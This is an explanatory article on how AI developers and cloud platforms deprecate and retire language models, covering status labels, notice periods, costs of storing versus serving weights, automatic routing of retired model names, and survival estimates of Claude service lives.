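# Model deprecation policies and the actual lifespans of AI models

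## What it means to retire an AI model

Retiring an AI model means withdrawing it from service. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new models several times a year and withdraw old ones on published schedules. A withdrawn model may still run somewhere, and its files may survive long after customers lose access. A model's lifespan can therefore mean the time a company offers it, the time people use it, or the time a copy of it exists.

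### Weights, serving and model names

A model consists of weights and the code to run them. The weights are numbers, often hundreds of billions, that the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. After training, the developer can store the weights in an ordinary file and copy it without loss, but needs suitable computers to run the model.

Serving a model means keeping it ready for use. A provider copies the model's weights from disk into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run it, and keeps them there while requests arrive. People send requests through a chat app or an API, which lets a customer's software use a model running on someone else's computers. Most large developers run their own API. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock (part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS) and Microsoft Foundry also host models from several developers.

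Every API request includes the name of a model. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version, usually with a date in its name, such as Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a different snapshot. Anthropic used to move its aliases to a new snapshot "typically within a week" of release, according to the September 2025 version of its *Models overview*. According to a July 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol, one of three models that OpenAI released together.

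According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, from the Claude 4.6 generation on, a name without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, refers to a single snapshot rather than an alias, and an updated version gets a new name. The snapshot's weights stay fixed, but Anthropic may still change the software around them, including the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each next word. These changes occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly.

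The difference between an alias and a snapshot matters at retirement because an alias can keep working after the provider withdraws the snapshot behind it. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether a notice about gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 applied only to that snapshot or also to the alias gpt-5-mini. It applies to both. OpenAI lists the two names together in its deprecation table, with a shutdown date of 11 December 2026.

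### Active, legacy, deprecated, retired

Providers use status labels to show how close a model is to withdrawal. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists four: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. Anthropic fully supports and recommends active models. A legacy model gets no more updates, and Anthropic might deprecate it later. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has named a replacement and set a retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail.

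Deprecation is a provider's announcement that it will withdraw a model, and retirement is the date from which the provider no longer serves it. The time between them is the notice period. For example, Anthropic deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026, a year and a day after the date in the snapshot's name, and retired it on 30 November, after a notice period of 61 days. Software that still requests the model now receives a "not found" error.

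Other companies use the same words differently. At Anthropic, a legacy model has no fixed end date. On Amazon Bedrock, a legacy model already has an end date and new customers can no longer adopt it, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Microsoft uses legacy as an optional stage to tell customers that newer, more capable models exist and that they should plan to move.

The meaning of "deprecated" varies even within one company. In Microsoft's documentation, a deprecated model still works for customers who have deployed it before. But when customers' software looks up a model's status automatically, Microsoft lists that same model as "Deprecating" and uses "Deprecated" for retired models. A program that waited for "Deprecated" before warning its owner would therefore send the warning after the model had stopped working.

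| Provider | Works, withdrawal not under way | Works, withdrawal under way | No longer served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Active, Legacy | Deprecated | Retired |
| OpenAI | Active | Deprecated | Shutdown |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Active | Legacy | End-of-Life |
| Microsoft, documentation | Preview, Generally Available, Legacy | Deprecated | Retired |
| Microsoft, API status | Preview, GenerallyAvailable | Deprecating | Deprecated |

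OpenAI uses "deprecated" differently for ChatGPT than for its API. Its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* uses "deprecated in ChatGPT" for models that the company had already removed from the app.

Instead of returning an error, a provider may use automatic routing, which sends requests for a retired model to a different one so that the customer's software keeps running. When two GPT-4o snapshots retired on Microsoft's Standard service on 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved the affected customers to GPT-5.1. Customers can switch off the upgrade, but their deployment then stops working at retirement. Microsoft customers with reserved capacity have to make the move themselves, as do all AWS customers.

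### Four endings and three spans

People tend to call a model "gone" when they can no longer find it where they used to. The word can refer to any of four events: a chat app removes the model, the developer retires it from its API, the last host stops serving it, or the last copy of the weights is lost.

A model can stay available on the API for months after it is removed from a chat app. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and in its announcement OpenAI (2026) told developers that nothing would change in the API for the time being. It later set the API retirement date for two GPT-4o snapshots at 14 January 2027, eleven months after the model left the app.

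Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it in its chat app for paying users and made it available on the API by request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A developer can therefore officially retire a model and still run it for users every day. OpenAI's wording allows for something similar. A model in the shutdown state no longer accepts requests "through the standard API", but some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

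Other hosts may keep offering a model long after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July 2025, but in early November 2026 the model was still on Amazon Bedrock in five regions. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gave end dates of 13 and 27 November, about sixteen months after Anthropic's. A host can also retire a model before its developer does. Microsoft set GPT-4.1's retirement on its platform for 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date for the same model. Some use may continue even after public hosting ends, since AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the developer. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody can say in advance who its last host will be.

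A model is permanently lost once no copy of its weights remains, because training again on the same data would in practice produce a similar model with different weights. The terms "retired", "shutdown" and "end-of-life" describe access and don't indicate whether the provider keeps the weights. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Customers cannot tell from the API whether a provider has stored or deleted a retired model, because the error is the same in both cases.

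Three spans follow from these endings:

- Service life is the time from a model's public release to its retirement on the developer's own API.
- Period of use is the time during which people in fact send the model requests, wherever it runs.
- Existence is the time during which at least one copy of the weights survives.

Claude Opus 3 came out in March 2024, so its service life was about 22 months. Its period of use and its existence both continued after that. For other models, the period of use may be shorter than the service life, because customers can switch to a newer model long before the old one retires. Removing a model from a chat app does not by itself end any of the three spans, although it is the ending that matters to people who used the model only there.

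Developers publish the dates needed to calculate a model's service life. Measuring its period of use requires traffic records, which mostly belong to the companies that run the models. It is easy to confirm that a model still exists when its weights are public, but when they are private, outsiders have to rely on the developer's word.

### Why providers withdraw working models

A retired model would still run as well as it did at release. Providers withdraw models mainly to free up computers for other uses. Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". According to its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly linearly with the number of models served.

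Accelerators that hold one model's weights cannot process requests for another model until the provider loads that model's weights. A popular model uses its memory efficiently because the chips can work on many users' requests at once, but a model with a handful of users still needs memory for at least one full copy. When customers move to a newer model, the processing work moves with them, but the old model keeps taking up that minimum memory until the provider switches it off. Each additional model therefore increases the minimum memory the provider needs.

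Other companies give similar reasons. Weights & Biases, which hosts other developers' models, may retire older ones "to prioritize the most in-demand and highest-quality offerings". Microsoft brings new models to its single-region service last, as older models retire and free up capacity there. Techzine quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-4.5, which the company kept for its Pro subscribers, takes "a lot of GPUs" to run. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it also said that retiring models lets it concentrate on those that most people use. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency, at shorter notice, if it turns out to have security or compliance problems.

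### The price of storing a model and the price of serving it

Anthropic gives no figures with its claim about cost, but list prices for rented hardware allow a rough check. This example is an illustration and does not describe any company's accounts. If a model has one trillion parameters (also called weights) and each takes up one byte, the file is about 1 terabyte (TB).

Storing the file is cheap. CloudZero, a firm that analyses cloud bills, puts 1 TB in Amazon's standard online storage at about $23.55 a month. A worked example in AWS's *Amazon S3* price list comes to $27.14 for a slightly more expensive kind of storage. In Amazon's cheapest archive, the file would cost about one dollar a month at the rate CloudZero quotes.

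Serving it takes a machine with enough accelerator memory to hold the whole file. AWS rents out a server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators and 1,440 gigabytes of such memory, so the weights fit and leave some 440 gigabytes for the requests in progress. The price in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* was $98.84 an hour in August 2026. With 730 hours in an average month, the two bills compare as follows:

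Storage: 1,024 GB × $0.023 = $23.55 a month

Serving: 730 hours × $98.84 = $72,153 a month

Serving a model costs about 3,000 times as much as storing it, though the ratio depends on when and how one rents the server. AWS raised these GPU reservation prices by about 20% on 1 July 2026, the second rise that year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026), and had planned another revision for October. A customer who commits to the same server for three years pays much less. The lowest three-year rate in Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price*, from March 2026, works out at about $35,900 a month, or about 1,500 times the storage bill.

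Storing the model would still cost far less than running it, even if the file were larger. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 2 TB and cost about $47 a month to store. It would no longer fit on the B200 server. The next larger server, which AWS (2026) describes as suited to trillion-parameter models, has 2.1 TB of accelerator memory, barely enough to hold the model, and costs $112.32 an hour, or about $82,000 a month.

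One server is also a low estimate for public access, because a provider needs spare machines in case of failure and more as traffic grows. A careful owner would also store several copies of the file, but three copies of the 1 TB file cost only $71 a month. Storing a single copy of each of ten retired models that size would cost less than $3,000 a year, while keeping one loaded server for each would cost about $8.7 million a year.

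A provider could avoid most of this expense by leaving the file in storage and loading it only when someone asks for the model. The B200 server can read from attached storage at up to 100 gigabits per second, so loading 1 TB would take at least 80 seconds. Two hours of use a day, at the same hourly price, would cost about $6,000 a month. But users would have to wait, and a server would have to be free when they asked, which is difficult for a company already short of capacity. Anthropic calls preserving weights a "small and low-cost first step" and says it is still exploring public access to select models after retirement while it reduces the cost and complexity.

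## What developers and cloud platforms promise in writing

Most large providers publish rules for retiring models so that customers have time to move their software to a new one. These rules contain two kinds of promise, a notice period before a model is retired and a minimum life, which is a commitment made at release not to retire the model before a certain date.

The rules give the most protection to generally available models, which a provider considers ready for everyday business use, and much less to preview models, which it releases early and may still change. Google sets out its rules for the Gemini API, its interface for developers, in *Gemini deprecations*, and has separate rules for Google Cloud customers.

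| Provider | Notice, generally available models | Notice, previews | Minimum life | Closed to new customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants and image models | As little as 2 weeks | None stated | No rule stated |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No separate rule | One year for recent models | No rule stated |
| Google, Gemini API | "Advance notice" of no stated length | 2 weeks | Earliest possible dates for some models | No rule stated |
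| Google Cloud | No length stated | No length stated | One year for recent models | 1 month before retirement |
| Microsoft Foundry | Date fixed at launch; reminder at least 60 days before | 30 days | 18 months; less for some developers' models | 12 months after launch |
| Amazon Bedrock, models from before 7 September 2026 | 6 months | No separate rule | 12 months on Bedrock | When the notice period starts |
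| Amazon Bedrock, newer models | 6 months or 45 days | No separate rule | Date on the model's own page | When the notice period starts |

### The developers' own rules

OpenAI promises a notice period but no minimum life. It gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, or three months for image models and specialised variants, such as gpt-5.3-codex for programming or o3-deep-research for long research tasks. It may retire models with "preview" in their names on as little as two weeks' notice, and advises against building critical software on them unless the customer can switch quickly. In its current list, gpt-5.3-codex gets six months' notice, twice its minimum, while GPT-4.1, which does not look like a specialised variant, gets only three.

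OpenAI's "active" label means only that the company has not announced a model's retirement. OpenAI could release a model, deprecate it the next day and shut it down six months later without breaking its policy.

Anthropic gives a shorter notice period, at least 60 days for publicly released models, but also sets a minimum lifespan. It lists a "Tentative retirement date" for each active model, given as "not sooner than" a specific day. For recent models that day is one year after release, so Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, should stay available until at least 22 September 2027. Models can stay available longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its date on 15 October 2026 and was still active at the end of November.

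Anthropic can also deprecate a model without announcing a retirement date, although its definition of a deprecated model includes having one. It deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026, and almost six months later the retirement date was still "to be announced".

A notice period and a minimum life protect different customers. Suppose a customer starts using a model that the provider has not yet deprecated. The time the customer can count on is whichever of these is longer:

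- the minimum life minus the model's current age
- the notice period

Anthropic promises at least 12 more months of access to a recent model on the day of its release, six months when the model is half a year old, and 60 days once it is about ten months old. OpenAI promises six months for a generally available model of any age. Anthropic's promise is therefore longer for a company that adopts new models immediately, and OpenAI's is longer for one that waits more than half a year.

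Google is less definite than either. It defines deprecation as the announcement that it no longer supports a model and will shut it down "in the near future". It lists only the earliest possible shutdown dates and promises to tell users the exact date in advance, but doesn't say how far in advance. For previews, it gives at least two weeks' notice.

The preview rules matter because they can apply to a company's leading model. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which it called its state-of-the-art reasoning model, as a preview on 18 November 2025 and shut it down on 9 March 2026, less than four months later.

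Developers can also change the earliest possible retirement date. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025 and at first told Google Cloud customers that it would retire the model exactly one year later. By May 2026 it had changed the date to "not before" 16 October. On 3 August Google removed the shutdown date from the Gemini API's documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an independent log of changes to the documentation.

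On 18 September Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before, to save capacity. It added that the models were not deprecated and would remain available "until further notice". Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 days later, on 2 November, and withdrew it on 1 December, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, a site that reproduces software companies' announcements. The model outlasted every date that Google had listed for it, but customers who had planned around any of those dates would have had to change their plans. Once Google deprecated the model, they had 29 days to move.

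Google also offers aliases ending in "latest" that point to the newest release of a given type of model. It pointed gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before such a change, but according to Tech Dev Notes, it clarified on 20 July 2026 that this applies to breaking changes, which can make existing software fail. A change that only alters the model's answers may come without an email.

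### The cloud platforms' rules

When Microsoft launches a generally available model on Foundry, it sets a retirement date, normally 18 months later. Customers can look up the date from the start, so Microsoft doesn't announce it separately, but it does send a reminder at least 60 days before retirement. Twelve months after launch, it closes the model to new customers, while existing customers can normally keep using it for the remaining six months.

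Microsoft decides who counts as an existing customer by subscription, the account through which a customer buys Azure services. A department with a new subscription cannot start using an older model, even if another department of the same company already uses it.

Microsoft tells customers when a model will retire long before it names the official replacement. It names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best available when customers have to move. Customers can usually test the replacement for about 90 days on Microsoft's most widely available service, but those with reserved capacity get only about 30 days to test it in their own region.

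Some developers set a life shorter than 18 months for their models on Foundry, such as 12 months, and Anthropic applies its own retirement dates to Claude models there.

Amazon Bedrock has two sets of rules, depending on when a model launched there. For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS promises at least 12 months on the platform, ending with a legacy period of at least six months during which customers already know the end date. AWS's list has some exceptions. In several regions, for example, Claude 3 Haiku reached its end date 34 days after entering legacy status.

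AWS no longer promises 12 months for every newer model. Each model's page gives the earliest date AWS may withdraw it and a legacy period of six months or 45 days. Most models have the six-month period, but customers now have to check each one before adopting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has no minimum date on Bedrock and follows OpenAI's own terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance.

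Under both sets of rules, an existing customer may lose access to a legacy model after 15 days without using it. A company that uses a model only to produce a monthly report could therefore lose access well before the end date.

Google Cloud blocks new access to a model one month before retirement. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists the model's retirement date on Google Cloud as 19 May 2027 "or later", a year after its release. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* lists 21 July 2027 for that model, also a year after release. Neither date applies to the Gemini API. Google stopped serving Gemini 3.5 Flash there on 8 October 2026, more than seven months before the model's earliest retirement date on Google Cloud.

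The retirement date that applies to a customer depends on who operates the service they use. Amazon and Google each offer Claude through two services. Anthropic operates one on each cloud and applies its own retirement dates, while the cloud company operates the other and sets the dates itself. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on its own platforms on 5 August 2026, but the model will stay on Amazon's Bedrock until 8 January 2027.

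AWS also sets end dates for models from smaller developers. On 30 September 2026 it gave legacy status to DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and several Mistral models, including Mixtral 8x7B, with an end date of 30 March 2027. It had already withdrawn Cohere's Command R and Command R+ in August, after a six-month legacy period. AWS warns that developers, including Cohere, may publish different dates for their own services.

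### Paying for more time

Some customers can pay to keep a model longer. Under AWS's older rules, a model with an end date after 1 February 2026 stays in the legacy state for at least three months, then enters "public extended access" for at least three more. Active users can keep using the model during extended access but should expect to pay a higher price, set by the model's developer. When the legacy period begins, AWS tells customers when extended access will start and any change in price, and it notifies them again before further increases.

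Claude Opus 4.1 became a legacy model on Bedrock on 8 July 2026 and entered extended access on 8 October. By then Anthropic had withdrawn the model from its own API. Customers could keep using it on Bedrock for another three months, at a price Anthropic was free to raise.

AWS does not include this paid stage in its rules for newer models, which leaves only private arrangements with the developer.

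After a shutdown date, OpenAI may offer dedicated capacity, which means computers that serve only one customer. The policy doesn't include a price or conditions, and interested customers have to ask OpenAI's sales team. One suitable server has an AWS list price of about $72,000 a month, so this option would be realistic mainly for large companies.

Microsoft refuses individual requests for extensions. It makes an exception in Azure Government, a separate cloud for public bodies, where it postpones a retirement if the replacement would otherwise have been available for less than 30 days.

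Fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples, can also last longer on Microsoft's platform. Customers there can use fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o until 1 October 2027, 18 months after Microsoft retired the original from its Standard service. On OpenAI's own API, fine-tuned copies of the same version stop working more than eight months earlier, on 14 January 2027, the same day as the original.

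### What happens to a request after retirement

The name of a retired model stays in a customer's software until someone changes it, so requests for the model keep arriving.

In the simplest case, the provider's server finds no model to run under the requested name and returns an error code instead of text. Anthropic uses code 404, which web servers return for anything they cannot find, and Google says that Google Cloud typically does the same. Microsoft uses 410, which means that something used to exist but is permanently gone. A 410 can help a programmer find the fault, because a 404 can also result from a misspelt name. With either code, the software gets no answer until its owner chooses another model.

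Microsoft can avoid the error with an automatic upgrade. Its customers create a deployment, which is a named set-up in their account that runs one version of a model. Their software sends requests to the deployment, so Microsoft can replace the version inside it without changing the name that the software uses. Microsoft gives customers on its standard services three settings:

- upgrade as soon as Microsoft chooses a new default version
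- upgrade only when the current version retires
- never upgrade

Microsoft carries out the upgrades region by region and publishes the schedule in advance. In March 2026, it moved Standard customers from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, which it had never offered on that service. It added the new model to eight regions as part of the upgrade. Customers who wanted to test GPT-5.1 first had to use another Microsoft service.

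The replacement can also depend on which cloud the customer uses. On the day Microsoft moved other Azure customers from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, it moved those in Azure Government to GPT-4.1. Where Azure Government had no matching service for the new model, Microsoft did not upgrade the old one.

Google's automatic routing requires no deployment or setting, because Google changes which model runs under the old name. According to Releasebot, a request for gemini-2.5-pro has gone through these steps since 1 December 2026:

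1. The customer's software sends a request for gemini-2.5-pro, as before.
2. Google passes the request to gemini-3.8-flash.
3. If the request is compatible with the new model, gemini-3.8-flash produces the answer.
4. Google charges the customer at the rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google likewise redirects requests for gemini-2.5-flash to gemini-3.5-flash-lite. In both cases it moved customers to a less powerful product line than it had recommended in June, when it listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the replacement for 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash as the replacement for 2.5 Flash.

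Software that relies on older features may get an error despite the routing. The newer models no longer accept the settings that control how randomly they pick words, and they no longer allow software to write the beginning of a reply. They also use a different setting for how long they reason and apply new checks when they call the customer's own programs. Releasebot reproduces Google's advice to check all of these points before the change.

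Moving off Gemini 4 Argon will be easier. Google made the model generally available on 13 October 2026 and called it its most capable model. According to Releasebot, Google gave two weeks' notice on 1 December that it would redirect requests for gemini-4-argon to gemini-4-carbon from 15 December. Argon will by then have been generally available for 63 days.

Both models accept the same requests and cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The bill may still change because Carbon can use more tokens to reason through a difficult task, and Google charges for those as output. Google advises customers to check their limits on reasoning and output, and how long their software waits for an answer.

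### When a name outlasts its model

Google had already used automatic routing before the November and December notices, according to its release notes. On 8 October 2026 it deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash and began sending their requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The release notes, where Google announces deprecations, contain no earlier warning about either model. Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash only 56 days before deprecating it.

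Customers who followed Google's advice could still have had their model changed without warning. Google recommends that most finished apps use a specific stable model, such as gemini-3.5-flash, because stable models "usually don't change". Since 8 October, requests for gemini-3.5-flash have gone to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Whether this is better than an error depends on what the customer needs. A shop's chatbot keeps answering questions even if its owner missed the announcement. A researcher who repeats an experiment from the summer may get different results without realising that a different model produced them. Microsoft's customers can choose an error instead by switching off upgrades, but Google's notices describe no such option.

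Routing also makes published shutdown dates harder to interpret. On 26 June 2025, Google redirected requests for two preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the finished model, but it lists the shutdown date for both as 2 December 2025, more than five months later. One of these previews, released on 6 May 2025, lasted 210 days by the listed dates but stopped receiving requests after 51.

For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the listed date does refer to the model. Google shut it down on 9 March 2026 and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The same column in Google's list can therefore show when Google shut down a model or when the model's name stopped working. Calculating how long a Gemini model lasted also requires checking the release notes for redirects.

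### What the rules leave open

The most important exceptions concern safety. OpenAI can shorten any of its notice periods if "safety or compliance concerns" require it. Microsoft reserves a similar right for security and compliance problems. Neither policy defines which problems are serious enough or guarantees any notice when they occur. Anthropic's 60-day notice period has no safety exception, but the company has not said what it would do if it found a serious danger in a model customers were still using.

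A notice period helps only the customers who receive the notice. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a deprecated model, and Anthropic emails those who use one through the Claude API. Anthropic tells customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves, even on platforms that it operates. OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS let customers' software look up a model's status, which is safer than relying on someone to read an email.

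It is unclear whether customers could enforce these promises. They appear in technical documentation, and none of the policies offers compensation if a provider withdraws a model early. Microsoft describes its timelines as commitments but refers customers to the Azure terms of service for details of emergency retirements. Google notes that the Gemini API and Google Cloud have separate terms of service. A company that needs an enforceable date would have to find one in its contract or negotiate one.

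Providers can also edit the documentation at any time, as Google did when it removed the dates for its Gemini 2.5 models. But when AWS changed its rules in September 2026, it applied the new rules only to models launched from then on and kept the 12-month minimum for models already on Bedrock.

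## What the record of retirement dates shows

A policy sets only a minimum, and developers often keep a model available for longer. Most generally available models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have lasted between one and two and a half years from their release to the day their developer stopped serving them. The Claude and GPT models released in 2025 have mostly had shorter lives than their predecessors.

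### Service lives of generally available models

Google publishes release dates next to its shutdown dates. Anthropic and OpenAI publish only the end dates, so the release dates below for Claude, GPT and o-series models (OpenAI's early reasoning models) come from the companies' launch announcements. A launch can come weeks after the date in a snapshot's name. For example, Anthropic launched claude-opus-4-5-20251101 on 24 November 2025.

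| Model | Released | Retired | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude 1.0 | 14 Mar 2023 | 6 Nov 2024 | 603 | 19.8 |
| Claude 2 | 11 Jul 2023 | 21 Jul 2025 | 741 | 24.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 21 Nov 2023 | 21 Jul 2025 | 608 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 4 Mar 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 672 | 22.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 Mar 2024 | 21 Jul 2025 | 504 | 16.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13 Mar 2024 | 20 Apr 2026 | 768 | 25.2 |
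| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 20 Jun 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 495 | 16.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 22 Oct 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 371 | 12.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 Nov 2024 | 19 Feb 2026 | 472 | 15.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 360 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 389 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 | 14.0 |
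| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 1 Mar 2023 | 13 Sep 2024 | 562 | 18.5 |
| gpt-4-0314 | 14 Mar 2023 | 26 Mar 2026 | 1,108 | 36.4 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 13 Jun 2023 | 23 Oct 2026 | 1,228 | 40.3 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 9 Apr 2024 | 23 Oct 2026 | 927 | 30.5 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 13 May 2024 | 23 Oct 2026 | 893 | 29.3 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 (due) | 891 | 29.3 |
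| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 27 Oct 2025 | 410 | 13.5 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 23 Oct 2026 | 675 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini | 31 Jan 2025 | 23 Oct 2026 | 630 | 20.7 |
| gpt-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 (due) | 640 | 21.0 |
| o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | 23 Oct 2026 | 555 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (due) | 604 | 19.8 |
| gpt-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (due) | 491 | 16.1 |
| gpt-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2027 (due) | 504 | 16.6 |
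| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 481 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 461 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 532 | 17.5 |

The end date for the two Gemini 2.5 models is 1 December, when Google began sending their requests to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The Gemini 2.0 dates are the earliest possible retirement dates on Google's list, so Google may have served those models slightly longer.

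OpenAI has kept its models longest. Every retired OpenAI model in the table except o1-mini lasted at least 18 months. No retired Claude model released after March 2024 reached 17 months.

How long OpenAI keeps a model in service depends partly on when the company next retires a batch of models, not only on the model's age. On 23 October 2026, it shut down seventeen model identifiers at once, a count that includes groups of fine-tuned models (Digital Matters, *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23*, 2026). They included gpt-4-0613, which was more than three years old, and o4-mini, which had been out for 18 months.

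Providers can also close a model to new customers long before they retire it. OpenAI closed gpt-4-0314 to new users on 10 January 2024, according to the August 2026 version of its *Deprecations*. Existing users had the model for three years.

### How long previews last

Averaging previews together with finished models would make a typical life look shorter than it is for most business customers. These are some of the preview models that the companies have withdrawn:

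| Preview model | Released | Retired | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 6 Nov 2023 | 26 Mar 2026 | 871 | 28.6 |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 28 Jul 2025 | 319 | 10.5 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite-preview | 5 Feb 2025 | 9 Dec 2025 | 307 | 10.1 |
| gpt-4.5-preview | 27 Feb 2025 | 14 Jul 2025 | 137 | 4.5 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-preview-05-20 | 20 May 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 182 | 6.0 |
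| gemini-3-pro-preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 111 | 3.6 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview | 3 Mar 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 83 | 2.7 |

All the previews released in 2025 or later lasted less than a year. Some stopped answering requests before their listed retirement dates because Google had redirected their names to other models. At least one of Google's release dates for previews appears to be wrong. Google lists gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 as released on 3 March 2025, about three weeks before the date in the model's name.

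The "preview" label was once a poor guide to how long a model would last. OpenAI served gpt-4-1106-preview, the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, for more than two years, longer than Anthropic served any Claude model. OpenAI announced the withdrawal of GPT-4.5 Preview 46 days after releasing it and gave developers three months to stop using it. VentureBeat reported that a reminder email in June 2025 still surprised many of them, and that one asked, "what was the purpose of this model all along?" OpenAI had described the model as an experiment that would inform later models.

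A stable release does not always last much longer than a preview. Google served the stable release of Gemini 3.5 Flash for 142 days, only a month longer than it served Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

### Estimating the life of a Claude model

The simplest estimate of a model's typical lifespan is the median lifespan of retired models, but this leaves out every model still running, including any that may last for years. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts those patients as having survived at least until then.

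The same method works for Claude models released since March 2024. Anthropic's list contains 29 of them, of which it had retired 11 and was still serving 18 on 5 December 2026. The calculation goes through the ages at which models retired, from the youngest to the oldest. At each age it needs two numbers:

- n, the number of models known to have been in service just before that age
- d, the number of models that retired at that age

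The share of models surviving at that age is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares together gives S, the estimated chance that a model is still in service after a given time:

S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) × …

No Claude model in this group retired before day 360. Sixteen of the 18 models still in service had been out for 303 days or less, so they drop out of the calculation before the first retirement. The result therefore depends only on the 11 retired models and the other two still in service, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

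Claude 3.7 Sonnet retired on day 360, which brings S to 12/13, or 92.3%. Claude Opus 4.1 retired on day 365 and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on day 371, which lowers S to 10/13, or 76.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 had not retired by 5 December, when it was 376 days old. Its fate after that age has not yet been observed, so it leaves the count without lowering S. That leaves nine models in the count just before Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 retire on day 389.

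| Age in days | n | Retired at this age | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 13 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.3% |
| 365 | 12 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 84.6% |
| 371 | 11 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 76.9% |
| 389 | 9 | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | 59.8% |
| 427 | 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.9% |
| 472 | 5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.9% |
| 495 | 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 29.9% |
| 504 | 3 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.9% |
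| 672 | 2 | Claude Opus 3 | 10.0% |
| 768 | 1 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 leaves the count at 416 days, so n falls to six before Sonnet 4.5 retires. The median is the first age at which S drops to half or below. That happens on day 427, so the estimated median service life is 14.0 months.

The median lifespan of the 11 retired models alone is also 427 days. Accounting for the models still in service does not change the median here, because most of them are too new to show what happens after the first year.

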